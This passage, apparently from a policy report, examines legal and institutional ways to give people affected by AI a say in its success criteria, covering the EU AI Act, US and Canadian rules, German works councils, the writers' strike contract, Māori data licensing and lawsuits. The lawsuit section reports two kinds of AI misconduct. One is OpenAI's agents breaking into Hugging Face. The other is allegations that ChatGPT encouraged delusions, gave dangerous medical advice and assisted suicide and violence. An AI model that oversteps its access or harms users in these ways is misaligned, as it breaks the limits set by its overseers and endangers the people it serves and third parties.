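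The groups might do better to vote on the tools rather than on abstract priorities. Tool Y would then beat each of the others by two to one, even though the groups' votes on the criteria form a cycle. A sensible compromise would be to agree on low minimums first and then vote on the remaining tools. With a minimum of 40 on each criterion, Tool X drops out and Tool Y beats Tool Z. The groups would still need to agree on the minimums, but that is easier than agreeing on a complete set of weights.

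### From a criterion to a decision

A fair test of lay criteria would compare them with criteria written by experts. A panel of applicants and a panel of engineers could each write criteria for the same benefits tool, with equal time and equal help from programmers. Several hundred other applicants would then read pairs of real cases and say which case in each pair the tool had handled better. If the lay panel's criteria predicted these answers more accurately, involving applicants would be worth the extra effort. If the two sets did equally well, departments could get useful criteria more cheaply from engineers, and the case for involving applicants would rest on their right to a say.

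Even good criteria are of little use if nobody acts on them. None of the five studies traced its participants' criteria to a decision to release a product or fund a project. Food Rescue Hero's tool comes closest, since charities use it every day, but the link between the tool and the participants' votes is uncertain.

Researchers could look for such an effect by asking companies and funders to record a provisional decision on each project, such as releasing, delaying or cancelling it. They would then show the decision-makers the affected public's scores for a random half of the projects. If the decision-makers changed their minds on 12 of 50 projects after seeing the scores, and on 3 of 50 without them, the difference would probably not be due to chance. A company that knows the criteria in advance might also improve its product before the test, so the researchers would need to compare earlier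 and later versions.

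## Legal and institutional ways to give non-funders a say

A benefits department can ask applicants for their criteria for success and then ignore the answers, unless a law, a contract or a court prevents it. Several arrangements do prevent this, at least for some people. Useful points of comparison are who gets a say, at what stage, whether they can question a project's purpose or only its metrics, what they can do if the funder ignores them, and who pays for their time.

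| | Who gets a say | When | Over the purpose? | If ignored | Who pays for their time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community-run grants | Members of the communities a fund serves | Before a project starts | Yes | They hold the decision | The fund |
| EU impact assessment | Nobody by right | Before first use | No | No direct remedy | Nobody |
| US federal memorandum | Users and the public, "where appropriate" | At any stage | They can comment on it | No direct remedy | Nobody |
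| Canadian directive | Mainly expert reviewers | Before launch | Rarely | No direct remedy | The department |
| German works council | Employees' elected representatives | Before monitoring starts | No | Courts can stop the employer | The employer |
| Union contract | Union members | During bargaining | Sometimes | Arbitration or a strike | The members |
| Community-held data | Whoever controls the data | Before training | Yes, for that data | They can refuse access | Usually the community |
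| State lawsuit | An elected or appointed official | After the harm | Rarely | A court can order changes | Taxpayers |

The grants, works councils, union contracts and data arrangements that let people decide something in advance mostly grew out of older disputes. Government rules written specifically for AI mostly create duties to assess, publish or listen.

### Conditions on a grant

A funder can make participation a condition of its money, as the Irish, Lacuna and Wellcome calls did in different ways. The condition matters most while the funder is choosing between applicants. Once a team has its grant, the people it promised to involve usually can't enforce that promise themselves. A funder could hold back, say, 30 per cent of the grant until community representatives confirm that the team agreed the success criteria with them. This would give the representatives less leverage than it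 seems, because their own community might lose the project if they refused to sign.

Lin and colleagues, who studied these calls, recommend that funders involve communities in designing them, support teams in building relationships with those communities, and pay for maintenance after deployment.

Participatory grant-making goes further, because members of the communities a fund serves choose the grants. FRIDA, a fund for young feminist groups, has let applicants vote on one another's proposals. The Disability Rights Fund puts disability activists alongside donors on the committee that allocates its money.

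Suppose a foundation gives a panel of benefits applicants €1 million to improve the benefits system. The panel could pay for a team of human advisers, a fraud detector, or a tool that finds people who haven't claimed what they are owed. It would therefore choose the purpose, which the Participation Council in Amsterdam never got to do. But the foundation still sets the budget and the theme, and the panel can only choose among the proposals it receives. If the foundation accepts only AI projects, the panel can't fund the advisers.

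The best evidence that giving non-funders a say changes how money is spent comes from public budgets. Porto Alegre in Brazil began letting residents help allocate city spending in 1989, and many other Brazilian cities copied it. In a 2014 study comparing municipalities, the economist Sónia Gonçalves found that those that adopted the practice went on to spend a larger share on health and sanitation, and that infant mortality fell. Cities chose whether to adopt it, so some other change in how they were run could explain part of the effect. The findings may also not carry over to AI, because people can tell that they lack a sewer much more easily than they can tell which AI proposal will work.

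Some people want communities to own the AI as well. Srivastava, in *Building Community Governance for AI*, calls for cooperatives and collectives to build and govern it. A cooperative's members are its funders, which removes much of the conflict between those who pay and those who are affected, but only for members. A cooperative bank that bought a credit-scoring model would still reject people who had no vote.

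### The European Union

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The benefits department and the bank would have to do an assessment, but a private retailer that ranks job applicants would not.

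The assessment must describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms they risk, how humans will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if those harms occur. The organisation then sends the results to a regulator. It doesn't have to say what would count as success or consult any of the people affected.

A recital, which is explanatory text at the front of the Act, says that organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of groups likely to be affected (reproduced in Springlex, 2024). Gill-Pedro, a law scholar at Lund University, notes that critics have faulted the final text for making this optional. The European Commission left the assessment itself out of its original proposal, Parliament added it, and member states then resisted it.

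ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, considers stakeholder engagement "essential" to these assessments and asked the Commission to consult on the questionnaire that organisations will fill in. If it included questions about whom an organisation had consulted, what those people said and what changed as a result, regulators would at least see which organisations had left the answers blank.

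European data protection law imposes a somewhat stronger duty. Organisations must seek the views of the people whose data they use when they assess risky processing, but only "where appropriate". The amended Article 27 lets organisations reuse parts of that data protection assessment, so they could rely on the same consultation, or the same decision that consultation wasn't appropriate, for both assessments.

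Article 27 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date, the EU postponed it through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services.

Under the text from the Council of the EU (2026), the rules for high-risk systems apply to a system already in use only if its design changes significantly, so a private bank could keep an unchanged credit model indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the benefits department introduced its tool in November 2027, it could run it unchanged for 33 months, which would produce 26,400 wrongful flags at a rate of 800 a month.

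### Complaints and explanations

Two other articles give individuals rights of their own. Under Article 85, quoted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to the regulator. The complainant doesn't have to be a victim, so an advocacy group could complain on behalf of job applicants who don't know that software ranked them. But the regulator only has to take complaints "into account", and the complainant has no right to an answer under the article.

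Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly harms them. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An applicant might learn that having several past addresses raised their risk score. They wouldn't learn why the department accepts four wrongful flags for each real error found, because the right covers only the individual decision.

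The EU didn't postpone either article. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general start date stayed in August 2026. An independent guide to the Act, *Section 4*, describes these remedies as the part that "individuals can invoke directly".

For now, affected people have little to invoke. A complaint has to allege a breach, and most of the duties that a benefits tool could breach don't begin until December 2027. The duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them also starts then, and people who don't know a system is involved rarely ask for an explanation. An organisation could also argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, which would postpone Article 86 in practice. However, the European Commission's *Recital 170* confirms that the complaint procedure doesn't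 replace existing remedies in EU and national law.

### The United States and Canada

US federal agencies briefly had a duty to consult people affected by their use of AI. In 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Under it, agencies "must consult affected communities" about AI that affects people's rights. If the feedback led an agency to conclude that a system would do more harm than good, the agency should not use it. Consultation could therefore bear on a project's purpose, although the agency still decided. For fraud detection, the memorandum suggested consulting a representative group if it was impractical to consult the targets of an investigation.

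OMB replaced memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21 in April 2025. Agencies must now "provide an option for end users and the public to submit feedback", where appropriate, and use that feedback to inform their decisions. Public hearings and usability tests are now only recommended. An agency could probably comply by putting a comment form on its website. The minimum practices also no longer include notifying people of adverse decisions or letting them opt out.

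Agencies must still test high-impact systems before using them, offer human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and write an impact assessment that states the system's purpose and expected benefit, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis. Someone in the agency who didn't work on the system must review the assessment. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Small, short pilots are exempt, so an agency could run a trial like Amsterdam's without asking for feedback, though it should let people opt out where possible.

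Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs reported on all 90 of its deployed high-impact systems and moved four others back to development or retired them, so the rules can affect projects. But the Department of Energy relabelled two systems as not high-impact, which exempts them. The Department of Homeland Security, whose agents use a face-matching app called Mobile Fortify, had posted no update. No agency in FedScoop's account said it had changed a system because of public feedback.

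Canada relies more on publication and outside experts. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before putting an automated decision system into production. This questionnaire gives the system an impact level from 1 to 4. Systems at level 2 or above also need a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The government's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* require departments to publish the assessment and the review's findings before launch, and extend the directive to internal uses such as hiring.

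The questionnaire has a section on consultation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* records that, after feedback on an earlier version, officials planned to add Indigenous groups and networks for equity-seeking people to the questionnaire's list of stakeholders. A department can record whom it consulted without doing what they asked. Still, early publication gives opponents something definite to criticise while the department can still change it. Amsterdam's city council members had less opportunity to do this, because they learned of Smart Check shortly before the pilot.

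None of these governments gives affected people a right to decide. Their rules leave the agency to set the success criterion, as does Australia's Statement 12, which doesn't specify who selects the metrics.

### What works councils can block

Since 1972, a German employer whose staff have elected a works council has needed the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor their behaviour or performance. German courts read "designed to" as "capable of", so the rule covers most software that records who did what.

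If the two sides can't agree, either can go to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The chair votes only if the others fail to reach a majority, and the result is binding. The employer pays for the committee and for council members' working time. Since 2021 the law has presumed that a council needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI, and the employer pays for the expert too. No other arrangement in the table covers costs as fully.

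A works council's legal challenge can change how an employer measures its staff. An insurer wanted software to record claims handlers' work steps and compare each person's figures with the group's. A conciliation committee approved a version of the system, but the company's central works council challenged the approval, and Germany's Federal Labour Court struck it down in 2017. The court held that recording most of what employees did, throughout their working hours, was a serious intrusion that the insurer's interests didn't justify. The same law would apply to an AI model that scored the same people, although this software wasn't AI.

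The right concerns monitoring, so a works council can't use it to veto AI on the grounds that jobs are at risk. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, largely because the employer couldn't see what staff did in those accounts. Many German workplaces also have no works council.

Works councils have a say over an employer's guidelines for selecting staff, including guidelines that AI draws up, so current employees can help set the criteria for job applicants. Council members may be sympathetic to applicants, but applicants can't vote them out.

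### What writers won by striking

The Writers Guild of America, the union for Hollywood screenwriters, obtained limits on AI through a contract. In 2023 it sought a say in how studios used AI, proposing that they not use it to write or rewrite scripts. The studios rejected this and offered consultation instead, through annual meetings to discuss advances in technology.

Members of the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that followed, AI can't be credited as a writer, and writers may use AI if the studio agrees but can't be required to. A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI. The guild didn't win the ban it wanted on training AI with its members' scripts, but it kept the right to argue that such training is unlawful.

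The contract set rules on what AI could replace, which bound even a studio that wanted to measure success by how few writers it needed. But the writers gave up months of income to get it, and so did camera crews and caterers who had no vote on the strike. Audiences had no part in the negotiations either. The approach also requires workers whom an employer can't easily do without, so it isn't available to people applying to a benefits department.

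### Control of the data

Communities without a contract may still have something a developer needs. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, ran a campaign in 2018 in which about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days. Outside companies became interested, including Lionbridge, an American firm that supplied AI training data. Te Hiku refused to sell the data and wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which developers must ask for permission and use the data in ways that benefit Māori.

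Te Hiku offered permission for particular uses rather than a sale, which would have let the buyer use the recordings however it liked. It can therefore reject a project because of its purpose, such as a company's plan to build surveillance software, even if the speech recognition would be excellent. Te Hiku also used the recordings for its own tools, so refusing outsiders didn't leave Māori speakers without the technology.

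The weakness of such a licence is that a developer may find the data elsewhere. OpenAI's speech model Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. By OpenAI's figures, this included 1,381 hours of Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku's campaign had collected. Te Hiku objected publicly, but its licence covered only its own recordings.

Benefits applicants have even less control, since they must hand over their data to get any money. A law could require the department to get approval for new uses of their records from a trust that represents them. Without such a law, the department wouldn't need the trust's agreement, because it already has the records.

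### Going to court

People who had no say beforehand can sometimes get one by suing, or by persuading a public official to sue. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

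The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true. If the states win or settle, they could obtain changes to the product as well as money. A settlement might require an outside test of how often ChatGPT gives dangerous answers to teenagers, with a limit that OpenAI must meet. People who never funded the company would then have helped set a criterion for its success. But the attorneys general would choose that criterion, and the families would depend on them to choose well. More than a dozen private suits give some families a more direct voice.

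Attorneys general can also act for people who were never customers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This route matters because Delaware lets only shareholders with sizeable stakes sue over how a public benefit corporation balances people's interests.

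In an earlier case, a lawsuit limited how the Houston school district could use a metric. The district scored teachers on their students' test results using a private company's secret formula, and the scores could contribute to a teacher's dismissal. The teachers' union sued, arguing that teachers had no fair way to check their scores. In 2017 a judge allowed that claim to go to trial, and the district settled. It agreed to set up a panel to discuss how it appraised teachers, and not to dismiss them based on scores that nobody could independently verify.

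So a suit can lead to consultation as well as compensation, but it usually comes late. Houston's teachers had lived with the scores for years, and a settlement with OpenAI can't undo a suicide. Courts also decide whether someone broke the law, and a bad success criterion is often legal. The threat of a suit may still make companies choose better criteria in advance.

### Cost and delay

Giving people a say in a large project can cost relatively little. Suppose the benefits department pays 20 applicants €150 a day for six days, and spends another €40,000 on a facilitator and an independent technical adviser. That comes to €58,000, about 11 per cent of the €535,000 that Amsterdam spent on Smart Check and its consultants. A charity with a €50,000 project couldn't afford this. Canada's approach of requiring more from projects with higher impact levels is sensible, as long as departments can't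 choose their own level too freely. The relabelling at the Department of Energy shows that they may be tempted to choose a level that suits them.

The objection about delay is harder to dismiss because there is evidence for it. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes studied German workplaces in 2019 and found that those with works councils had less digital technology than comparable ones without. But where many employees did physically demanding work, works councils were associated with more digital technology. This is consistent with employees resisting some tools and welcoming others. We can't tell from the data whether any tools they resisted were worth having, and workplaces with councils may differ in other ways.

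### Vetoes and moving elsewhere

A small group with a veto could block a tool that would benefit most people. Te Hiku could in principle refuse a use that many Māori speakers wanted, and a works council could hold out for an unrelated concession. Germany's conciliation committee limits the works council's veto, because a council that refuses every compromise can lose the committee's vote. A benefits department could set up a similar committee with equal numbers of officials and applicants and a neutral chair. The department couldn't ignore the applicants, although they couldn't stop the project on their own. An elected legislature would have to authorise the committee.

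Research on companies suggests that sharing decisions with workers does firms little harm. In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed the European evidence on works councils and employees' seats on company boards. They found that the effects on firms and workers were mostly zero or slightly positive. One explanation is that these rights give workers less power than people assume, so the findings should reassure employers more than employees.

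Companies can also threaten to take their business to places with weaker rules. This threat comes mostly from developers, because a benefits department can't move abroad and a rail operator needs its controllers near the railway. In one small test of this, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI evidently preferred changing its terms to leaving Italy. A small country, or the few thousand speakers of a minor language, would have less bargaining power.

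Governments may relax their rules before any company leaves. The EU postponed Article 27 partly because technical standards weren't ready and partly to simplify its rules for business. The US dropped a duty to consult after about a year and put a feedback option in its place. Works councils' rights over monitoring have lasted for more than 50 years, probably in part because unions and the councils themselves have been there to defend them. Benefits applicants, who may need the system for only a few months, would find it much harder to keep a right they had won.
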